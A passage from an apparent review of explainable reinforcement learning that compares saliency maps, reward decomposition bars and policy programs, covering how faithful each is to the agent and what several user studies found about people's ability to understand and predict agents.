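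Bashir and colleagues use a language model as a stand-in for the reader. Their score, LINT, uses three copies of GPT-4:

1. The first copy receives the program and explains it in everyday language, without programming terms or line-by-line instructions.
2. The second checks the explanation for jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. The third receives the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.

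The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and rebuilt programs. To test it, the researchers made programs harder to read without changing what they do. In a first test with ten small programming tasks, GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the versions from a contest for unreadable code. They then added useless lines to 20 computer-written MicroRTS policies:

| Measure of similarity | Original program | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added | Another program picked at random |
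|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action in the same state | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Same result against the same opponent | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

The score fell as the programs became more cluttered, and ten human-written policies showed the same pattern. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs were no closer to the originals than a random program from the same set. Programs in this set tend to resemble each other because a single search produced them for the same map. Programs made for a different map chose the same action as the originals only 56.4% of the time.

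LINT assumes a reader has the same knowledge as the language model. Bashir and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, but less knowledge of an unusual programming language than the people who use it. They also advise against training a system to maximise the LINT score, because the explanations could become hidden copies of the code. A stronger language model might also rebuild a program that people still find unreadable.

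The explanation may not account for all of the similarity between a reconstruction and the original program. The second MicroRTS program described above was one of these reconstructions, and like the original, it trains workers above the base and light units to the left of the barracks. The explanation mentions neither direction, so GPT-4 must have guessed them or taken them from elsewhere in its instructions. But it did need the explanation for most of the program. When the researchers just asked it to write a good policy for the same map, the result matched the original's wins and losses only 42% of the time.

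### How small can a policy become?

If smaller programs are easier to read, researchers can try to shrink a policy until its performance suffers. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, did this on ten control tasks. They first fitted a tree with up to 1,024 leaves to each trained network, and then removed branches in three ways. The most successful on most tasks works as follows:

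1. Run the policy and count how often it visits each part of the tree.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited parts.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward. If the reward has fallen too far, put the batch back and try each half of it separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, and repeat.

The method limits both the reward lost in a single step and the total reward lost. Suppose the original tree earns 200, a step may lose at most 5% of that, and the reward may not fall below 80% of it. The method can then replace a tree that earns 185 with one that earns 175, but it never accepts one that earns less than 160. The check on reward is necessary because a rarely visited branch may prevent a crash.

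These are some of the steps for Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, where a score of 200 counts as solving the task:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves is 97% smaller than the first one and earned 13% less reward. It did much better than trees more than three times its size. Removing bad branches may have helped, but the scores vary so much between runs that chance could explain much of the difference. How much the smaller tree helps a reader depends on the task. If both trees were balanced, reading the whole policy would take 31 comparisons instead of 1,023, but working out one action would take 5 instead of 10.

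On most tasks, the reward declined slowly as the tree shrank and then dropped sharply. Occasionally it rose, as in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. On some harder tasks, most of the loss in reward came before pruning. In Walker2d, where the agent controls a simulated two-legged robot, the network earned a reward of 3,917 and the tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned only 1,815. Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of leaves and did not test the trees on people. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to read than a smaller one.

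A designer can also shorten a tree by allowing more complicated tests. In the 2024 study, INTERPRETER's programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees that could test only one input at a time performed much worse, even with many nodes. The shorter programs therefore depend on subtractions between inputs, including some that are hard to interpret.

The 2025 study found that no one type of policy had the best trade-off between size and performance in every game. A small neural network did best in Lunar Lander, and a tree did best in Pong. The largest policies did not solve Pong, perhaps because simpler ones generalize better. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Pong had 20 inputs in this study and Seaquest had 180, and none of the small policies solved Seaquest.

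### What happened when people used them

Evidence from human studies is limited. The largest experiment had 231 participants and the smallest had 19, and no experiment compared trees of different sizes.

In the smallest, part of the 2024 study, Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine learning practitioners four kinds of Pong policy: polynomial equations, a very long list of rules, a set of weighted logical rules, and the program above. Participants rated each from 0 to 10 for qualities such as how well they could follow it and how far they trusted it. The program got the highest average ratings. But Kohler and colleagues told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and nobody had to predict an action, so the ratings show only that the program looked readable to specialists.

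The researchers also corrected two programs by hand. The Pong program uses the enemy's height, which almost always matches the ball's during training, so it plays worse when the enemy stands still. Replacing `enemy.y` with `ball.y` fixed this without retraining. In Seaquest, two added lines sent the submarine to the surface with the divers it had collected. The share of runs in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Some of the same researchers had identified both faults in earlier work, so these examples show that the code is easy to correct, but not that a reader would have noticed them.

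Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, directly tested whether people could predict what an agent would do. They recruited 231 people online, 46 of whom had some computing experience. Each person watched a simulated car drive on a motorway, then saw four short clips and chose the car's next actions from five options. They then answered the same questions again with a description of the car's policy. Depending on the group, the description was a decision tree, a program with the same logic, text generated from a template, or a simplified version of that text.

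People got an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the template text. A second score also took confidence into account. Each answer added between 0.2 and 1 point if correct, or subtracted that amount if wrong, depending on how sure the person was. The score was the change in the total from the first round to the second, so it could range from −8 to 8. On this measure, people scored about 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program than with the simplified text.

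People, however, rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program the hardest to use, and one participant called it "functionally useless". The type of description had no significant effect on trust. The simplified text did relatively better on the second score among people with little computing experience. Every group received a description, so the experiment can compare the four formats but can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the clips twice. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports the same experiment, so it does not provide independent support.

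People can predict an agent more easily when they have nothing else to do. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports one experiment with spectators and another with players. Both used Minecraft, a building game, with a computer-controlled teammate that gathers materials while a human builds a house.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play that paused every two minutes for questions. Each person saw three versions: one without an explanation, one with a short phrase giving the teammate's current decision, and one with its full decision tree. Both explanations helped people understand the teammate's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Neither explanation helped them perceive what was happening on the screen.

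In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people as they built the house with the teammate. The 13 slower players, whom the paper calls novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than without an explanation, but the tree gave them no significant benefit. The 17 faster players, or experts, took longer when they had an explanation, and longer still when the display also showed how the teammate guessed the player's next move. Players overall still rated the teammate as more intelligent when they could see its tree.

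Paleja and colleagues suggest that the explanations didn't help experts enough to justify the attention needed to read them. They divided the players into novices and experts only after seeing two clusters in the players' solo building times, so another experiment would need to confirm the difference between the groups. The trees were also far simpler than most learned policies. The researchers designed them by hand and gave each only four leaves.

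## Which kind of explanation is most faithful to the agent?

A policy program that chooses the actions itself is the most faithful of the three kinds of explanation, because there is no separate network for it to misdescribe. If a network chooses the actions, a program that people can follow will still mislead them if it doesn't match the agent. In that case, the most faithful kind depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the agent's rule for choosing actions or to predict what will follow from an action, since it can be right about one and wrong about the other.

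### Describing a choice and predicting its results

Reward bars describe the choice correctly whenever the agent takes the action with the highest sum of component values. This is true even under the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), where each component value assumes a different future policy. In the earlier example with gold and treasure, the HRA agent waits because waiting has the highest total. But the bars are wrong as a prediction of future reward, because the agent keeps waiting and collects nothing.

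The bars give correct predictions only if each component value matches that component's return under the agent's actual policy, as drQ's values do in the same example.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write that reward decomposition faithfully represents the agent's decision model, whereas saliency maps may not. They don't separate this from the claim that the decomposition predicts rewards correctly. Because they trained their agents with HRA, the bars show how the agents chose but may be wrong about the rewards that followed. They checked that HRA learned about as well as an ordinary agent in their driving task, but good driving doesn't show that the component values are correct.

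An explanation can also predict well without describing how the agent chose its action. In soft actor-critic and similar methods, one network chooses the actions, and the value networks only guide its training. Accurate component values might show that braking avoids a crash, even though the network that chose to brake never calculated the value of crashing.

A saliency map measures only how much an output changes when someone alters part of the input in a particular way. This is evidence about the agent's rule near one state, and it doesn't predict any rewards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two maps from an image classifier, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

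Component values show one step of the agent's calculation, because the agent adds them up to choose an action, but the network that produces each value remains unexplained.

A program that controls the agent shows the whole rule from its input to the action, but not how any object detector that supplies the input works. The program doesn't predict rewards, so someone who wants to know the result of an action still has to run the program in the game or a simulator.

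### When 99% agreement is not enough

A distilled program only imitates the network that chooses the actions. Researchers usually report its agreement, the share of states in which both choose the same action. Even high agreement leaves room for many differences over a long run. If the two agree on 99% of steps and the errors are independent, the probability that a run of 100 steps contains no disagreement is

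0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

| Agreement per step | No disagreement in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Errors may also cluster. Suppose a lap takes 100 steps and passes one barrier, and the program copies the network on every step except the one where it should swerve around the barrier. Agreement is still 99%, but the program scrapes the barrier on every lap. If the same number of disagreements all fell in one lap out of 20, the program would match the network on the other 19.

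Agreement measured on the network's own runs also doesn't show how well the program matches the network in states that only the program reaches. Like VIPER, the method in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore collects training states from the tree's runs too.

The cost of a disagreement depends on where it happens. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, uses an exact formula for the return that a program P loses by replacing a network N:

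J(N) − J(P) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_{s∈D} d(s) [ Q_P(s,a_N) − Q_P(s,a_P) ]

J is the expected return from the start of a run, and D is the set of states where the network and the program choose different actions, a_N and a_P. The weight d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The bracketed term is the advantage of taking the network's action once and then following the program.

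At the barrier, the bracket is 90 − 81 = 9. If the car gets there ten steps into a run and γ is 0.9, failing to swerve loses 0.9¹⁰ × 9, or about 3.1 points. Disagreements on an open straight where both lanes are worth the same don't reduce the score, however many there are.

Someone who knows only the agreement rate has to assume that every disagreement loses as much return as possible. In Garrido-Merchán's test, a small game about fetching a key and opening a door, the best possible return is 0.81. With 1% disagreement, the worst-case formula allows a loss of up to 198. Using the return actually lost at each disagreement lowered this limit by a factor of about 13,700 in the typical run with a well-trained network. But this required exact calculations over all 16,944 states, which would be impossible for most video games.

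A program can also outperform its network by acting differently from it. When Garrido-Merchán's networks were only partly trained, the method edited the copied programs and kept the edits that raised the return. The edited programs matched the network in only about 71% of the states the network visited, but they got a higher return in all 15 runs. Garrido-Merchán calls the result "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone". The repaired program would be a better agent than the network but a poor explanation of it.

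Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found a similar split when they imitated a deep Q-network that played Lunar Lander:

| Imitation | Agreement with the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (one weighted formula per action) | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues treat return as the more important measure. That is reasonable for choosing a program to replace the network, but formulas that earn twice the network's return are also unfaithful to it, because anyone who studied them would expect the network to be a much better pilot than it is. Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. In both Atari games the researchers used, the agent trained with A2C took the same action at every step, so a one-line program could have copied it perfectly.

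### A test for each kind of explanation

A researcher can test component values as predictions by picking an action, simulating the rest of the run after it, as TalkToAgent does, and comparing each component's discounted return with the value shown by its bar. This also tests actions the agent rejected, which watching ordinary play cannot do. For the HRA agent's decision to wait, both simulated returns would be 0, while the bars show 9 for gold and 10.8 for treasure.

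If chance affects the results, the test needs many runs. Suppose the returns for one component have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 runs per action, each average has a standard error of 2, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.8, which is too large to confirm a 1-point entry in an RDX.

*xSRL* (2024) reports such a comparison for agents with separate values for task and risk. Among the agents with an added safety mechanism, the most accurate risk values still had a normalised error of 33.2%. It is much easier to check that the bars describe the agent's choice, because this only requires confirming that the agent takes the action with the highest total.

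The best way to test a claim based on a saliency map is to alter the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate this with a method called FAX. A language model drafts an explanation of an agent's action from the output of several explanation tools, then splits the draft into claims. If one claim is that the agent made a pickaxe to mine iron, FAX can remove the iron and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim.

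The researchers tested FAX on three agents with different goals in Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools. A second language model used each explanation to predict the agent's action in five altered situations, and the researchers checked each prediction against the agent's real action.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without a fixed procedure | 14% |
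| Language model that only reflects on its draft | 18% |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% |
| FAX | 46% |

The three methods that used a language model all scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so a fluent explanation was not necessarily a faithful one. The predictions came from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation with simpler claims may have had an easier test. Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong.

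To test whether a distilled program is faithful to the network, the researcher runs the program and records its return and how often the network would have chosen the same action at each step. Comparing the program's return with the network's shows how much the disagreements matter.

Proofs about a distilled program need a further check because they don't automatically apply to the original network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, copied the policies of a group of drones into decision trees with about 1,800 tests each. The trees agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. When Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original networks, the results for safety properties differed from the trees' results by less than 0.6 percentage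 points. Even with that difference added, the collision probability would stay under 1%, but this conclusion depends on simulations, so it isn't a proof about the networks.

### Problems with scores that hide part of the input

Altering a game takes work, so researchers often remove the features that an explanation ranks highest instead, and measure how far the agent's performance falls. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common way to measure faithfulness, where a larger fall is a better score. Recent studies of image classifiers show that the result depends heavily on the details of the test.

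Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a network that classifies breast scans. They removed regions in order of saliency and measured the network's confidence, so lower scores are better:

| Map | Regions painted black | Regions left out of the network's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
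| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

Neither saliency method clearly beat a random map when image regions were painted black, but both did when the regions were left out instead. The black patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were, because they were unlike anything in its training data. Leaving regions out avoids this problem, but only works for networks that process an image through attention.

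*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that existing tests often do not reliably distinguish real saliency methods from random maps. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that an obviously wrong map called Fake-CAM scored higher than leading methods.

Two reasonable scores can also disagree about the same explanation. In an invented example, a driving agent sees a barrier, a sign warning of the barrier and an arrow pointing left:

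| What the agent can see | Probability of swerving left |
|---|---|
| Barrier, sign and arrow | 0.9 |
| Barrier and sign | 0.6 |
| Sign and arrow | 0.9 |
| Barrier alone, or sign alone | 0.6 |
| Arrow alone | 0.2 |

One explanation of the swerve cites the barrier, and another cites the arrow. The better explanation depends on the score used. Sufficiency measures how much the probability of the swerve falls when only the cited feature is kept, so a smaller fall is better. The fall is 0.3 for the barrier and 0.7 for the arrow, which favors the barrier. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when the cited feature is hidden, so a larger fall is better. The fall is 0 for the barrier, because the sign gives the same information, and 0.3 for the arrow, which favors the arrow.

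Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the score has to be chosen according to what the explanation claims. Sufficiency suits the claim that seeing the barrier was enough to make a swerve likely, while comprehensiveness suits the claim that the car would have been less likely to swerve without the arrow.

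In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to end such conflicts. They prove that one set of importance scores would be the best possible on ten common tests if it correctly ranked the effect of hiding every combination of features. But such a set may not exist. In the example, when the barrier is visible, hiding the arrow causes a fall of 0.3 and hiding the sign causes none. When the barrier is hidden, hiding the arrow still causes a fall of 0.3, but hiding the sign causes a fall of 0.7. No fixed scores can rank the sign and the arrow correctly in both cases.

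### Rudin's case against explaining networks

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that need no added explanation. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

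Agreement also doesn't show that two models use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its predictions, found that the simple model used race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the simple model could use race even if COMPAS doesn't. Similarly, the Pong program that follows the enemy's paddle could match a network that follows the ball, and only a test in which the paddle and ball move differently would reveal the difference.

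Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. This argument is strongest for data with meaningful columns, and Rudin accepts that images are harder. The evidence for agents is mixed. Verma and colleagues' racing programs were slower than the networks, while GPT-6 Astra's programs usually beat a standard neural method but were not always readable.

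According to several replies, explanations of black boxes can still have value even though they are partly false. *SIDEs* (2024) points out that science relies on idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, so researchers should ask which simplifications succeed and which mislead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that users must know where an explanation departs from the truth. An average agreement rate doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't identify the states where a program and its network differ.

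*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations can give people a general grasp of a model but cannot explain why it behaves as it does. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI systems more accurate. That argument supports the usefulness of these explanations but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model.

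Rudin's dilemma applies most directly to distilled programs, which are separate models. Reward bars come from the network's own calculation, so they can be exactly right about one part of it without reproducing the rest. But Rudin's criticism of saliency maps, that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much, also applies to reward bars.

| Explanation | What it explains | What it requires | How to check it |
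|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | How an output responds to one kind of change in the input | A trained network and a way to alter its input or calculate gradients | Alter the game state and see whether the agent behaves as claimed |
| Component values | Which kinds of reward decide between actions | Named components and a learned value for each | Confirm that the agent acts on the sum, and compare the values with simulated returns |
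| Program that controls the agent | The whole rule from the program's input to the action | A program that performs well enough, and often an object detector | Trace the code for any input, and prove some properties |
| Distilled program | An approximation of the network's rule | A trained network and a set of states to imitate | Measure agreement and return on the program's own runs |

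## Which explanations help people understand or predict an agent?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader, so researchers also have to test explanations on people. The most direct comparison of saliency maps with reward bars is an experiment at Oregon State University with 124 people who were not computer science majors and had never taken an AI course. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* gave the first results in 2019. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues published a longer analysis of the same participants in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

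### Maps and bars in a small strategy game

The researchers built a simple game in which the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map. At each decision, the tank has to attack an object in one of the four quarters around it. Damage to enemies earns points, and damage to the tank or its allies loses points. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The agent had learned six component values with drSARSA, including one for damaging enemy forts and one for destroying friendly forts.

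The researchers made the saliency maps by altering whole objects instead of pixels, such as turning a friend into an enemy or a large fort into a small one. They then measured how much a component value changed.

Each participant worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the game, predicted which object the tank would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did and, depending on their group, saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Because participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier explanations. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

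The researchers scored these descriptions for four ideas, worth 25 points each: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer observations and deducted a few points for mistakes.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, or nearly one of the four ideas. Everyone who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored higher than everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.086). Both comparisons include the people who saw both explanations, so neither shows that one explanation is enough by itself.

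Much of the advantage of the reward bars may come from people realising that the agent maximises its score. Of the 62 people who saw the bars, 36 mentioned this, compared with 10 of the 62 who did not. This difference adds about 10 points to the participants' average score, and a rough calculation puts the whole advantage of the bars at about 14 points. The tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so people could have picked up the idea without learning anything from the values shown.

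The group with both explanations also had more detailed saliency maps, with up to four rows compared with one for the group with maps alone. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this, so the extra maps may account for some of the benefit of combining the explanations.

### What people noticed about the agent

The agent had a fault that showed only in its component values. The values for damage to friendly forts were strongly negative even when the agent was attacking an enemy, as if it would hit its own side later. After training, however, it seemed to attack allies only when it had no other target. The values were wrong because drSARSA had learned them for the training policy, which sometimes attacked allies at random.

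Eight participants noticed this excessive fear, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the probability that all eight would come from that group would be about 0.3%. But the other 54 people who saw the bars missed the fault, and those who noticed it did not necessarily understand its cause. One supposed that the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts. The researchers found the real cause only by investigating how the agent had learned.

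Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent became reckless when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen the maps. This evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten.

### Predicting the next move

People's accuracy in predicting the agent's next target depended mainly on the situation, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. On four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right. On two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Each of the four groups, including the one without explanations, was the most accurate on several decisions.

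People who had seen reward bars were more accurate at all three decisions with an enemy tank on the map. Many people expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or because it threatened an ally, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. The reward bars seemed to help, perhaps because none of the six reward components was for tanks.

At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues think the agent's own health mattered there, which people could see from the saliency maps but not from the bars.

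People who saw reward bars often predicted an action by imagining its explanation, for example by asking which target would have the tallest bars. People with only saliency maps did this much less often (p = 0.00005). Those with only reward bars also referred to the current state of the game less than the other groups. It is unclear whether this way of reasoning improved their predictions.

At three decisions, the people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps were the least accurate, and those who saw neither were the most accurate. At one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations gave exactly this reason, while one with both tried to weigh the agent's health, which objects were enemies and the enemies' health. Participants with both had a lot to consider, because each decision had 24 reward bars and each bar had five saliency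 maps.

At every decision, seeing both explanations added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone added together. The people with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Among people who saw any explanation, those with reward bars reported more mental effort than those with only maps (p = 0.007). Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one.

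### Which moments should people see?

Most agents make thousands of decisions, too many to explain one by one. A policy summary is a short set of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested whether such summaries work better with saliency maps. They recruited 133 people online and showed them three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. One agent had the ordinary reward, one earned rewards only for power pills (which make ghosts edible for a while), and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

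Some participants saw clips of typical moments, which the researchers picked at random. Others saw clips of important moments, where the best action had a much higher Q-value than the second-best action. Half of each group saw the clips with a green saliency map laid over the game. The researchers made the maps by tracing the Q-value of the chosen action back through the network's layers to the pixels.

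Participants then chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the one that scored more. They also named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining a point for a correct object and generally losing a point for a wrong one.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Correct choice of agent | Average score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | No | 54% | 1.50 |
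| Typical moments | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Important moments | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, clips of important moments led to significantly better results on both tasks than clips of typical moments. Adding maps did not significantly improve results on either task. It came closest to doing so when people chose an agent based on clips of typical moments (p = 0.062). On the other task, scores for the same clips were much lower with maps. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvements, but the p-value of 0.965 suggests that the maps may have done harm on this task.

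The maps did seem to help people see that the agents paid most attention to the area around Pac-Man. Among people who watched clips of important moments, those who also saw maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.088). Most people did not mention the green highlighting when they gave reasons for their answers. Participants with AI training did better at choosing agents when they had maps, but each group had only four or five such people.

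Iyer and colleagues had also asked people to predict an agent's actions with the help of saliency maps. Huber and colleagues note that this earlier study found no clear advantage from the maps.

### Judging an agent's priorities

Three of the same researchers then replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. Septon and colleagues ran one experiment with a car on a motorway and another with Ms. Pac-Man. They recruited 164 people for each, and kept 127 in the first and 159 in the second after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

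The agents in each game had different priorities. One of the four driving agents, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants looked at five or eight moments of an agent's play and, for each pair of rewards, said which one the agent prioritized or whether it favored neither.

As in the earlier study, some people saw typical moments and others saw important ones. People without reward bars saw these moments as videos, and people with bars saw them as still pictures. The motorway pictures had bars for every action, but the Ms. Pac-Man pictures had them only for the action the agent chose.

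Reward bars significantly improved people's judgements in both games. In the motorway game, the p-values were 0.014 for typical moments and 0.018 for important ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, both were below 0.001. The choice between typical and important moments made a significant difference only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only without bars (p = 0.002).

The bars were less decisive when two priorities were close. The next table shows how often people correctly judged two such cases: the driver above and a Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued ghosts slightly more than ordinary pills.

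| What people saw | Fast driver | Ghost hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments, video | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments, video | 26% | 30% |
| Typical moments, reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments, reward bars | 55% | 31% |

For the ghost hunter, people did about as well with videos of important moments as with bars for the same moments. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

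Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have suited reward bars too well. Participants had to judge which reward an agent preferred, and the bars showed a number for each reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, the reward weights did not directly determine an agent's preferences, because the maze has far more ordinary pills than power pills or ghosts. The researchers therefore worked out the correct answers from the agents' Q-values and actions over several games. Participants with reward bars saw Q-values from the same agents, so they had some of the evidence used to determine the correct answers.

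The agents also learned with HRA, so any errors in its component values could appear in both the answer key and the bars. The motorway result is better evidence because its correct answers followed from the rewards the researchers had set. But it shows only that the bars helped people rank an agent's priorities, not that people could have predicted how much reward the agent would collect.

### Identifying an agent's goal

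Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set a harder task ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to pick the agent's goal from the four. They did this four times for each of four kinds of explanation:

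- A video of the agent in a similar situation during its training.
- A chart and short text giving the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, from temporal reward decomposition.
- A sentence giving the agent's next action.
- A SARFA saliency map.

Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
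|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards over time | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The videos were the only explanation that helped people identify all four goals. Even so, accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts, and many people confused these two goals. Only 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of the four video questions right, but the next highest number was nine, for rewards over time.

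With a chart of expected rewards over time, people correctly identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent that expected negative rewards, so they could recognise it by the minus signs. For the other three goals, they averaged about 30%. A positive reward three steps ahead could have come from a dot, a ghost or staying alive, and the chart didn't show which.

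With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people inferred a goal from what the map highlighted, but that those features were important to the network for a different reason. Overall accuracy was 22.5%, which could be the result of guessing, since guessing would give about 25%.

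These results come from one game and only four questions per explanation. Some participants said they did not understand the explanations or the task, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores. The agents also made some moves that didn't serve their goals, which could have made the goals harder to recognise.

Towers and colleagues did not test policy programs or bars that show each type of reward separately. Such bars would be hard to include fairly, because a bar labelled "dots" would almost reveal the answer.

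### Confidence is a poor guide

Towers and colleagues show why it is unreliable to evaluate an explanation by asking people how well they understood it or how much it helped, as many studies do. People gave the explanation showing rewards over time the lowest rating for understanding, although their answers with it were the second most accurate. They rated the sentence giving the next action almost as highly as the training video, but were right about half as often with it. They were confident in nearly half of their answers based on saliency maps, but only 24% of those confident answers were correct.

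For the videos, people who were more confident were generally right more often. But for the next action, only 20.8% of the 48 most confident answers were right. A researcher who had only the ratings could not have known whether confidence tracked accuracy.

Septon and colleagues similarly found that people who saw reward bars judged the agents more accurately than people who saw videos of important moments, but were no more confident or satisfied. Ratings and accuracy do sometimes agree, as in the 2021 study, where people who saw clips of important moments were both more accurate and more satisfied when naming the objects that mattered to the agents.

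Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings can depend on who the participants are and how the researchers word each question. They still recommend ratings for finding out what people prefer. These are the objective measures they propose for explanations meant to help people find faults in an agent:

| What researchers measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next action or actions | The action may be easy to guess, and it says little about the long run |
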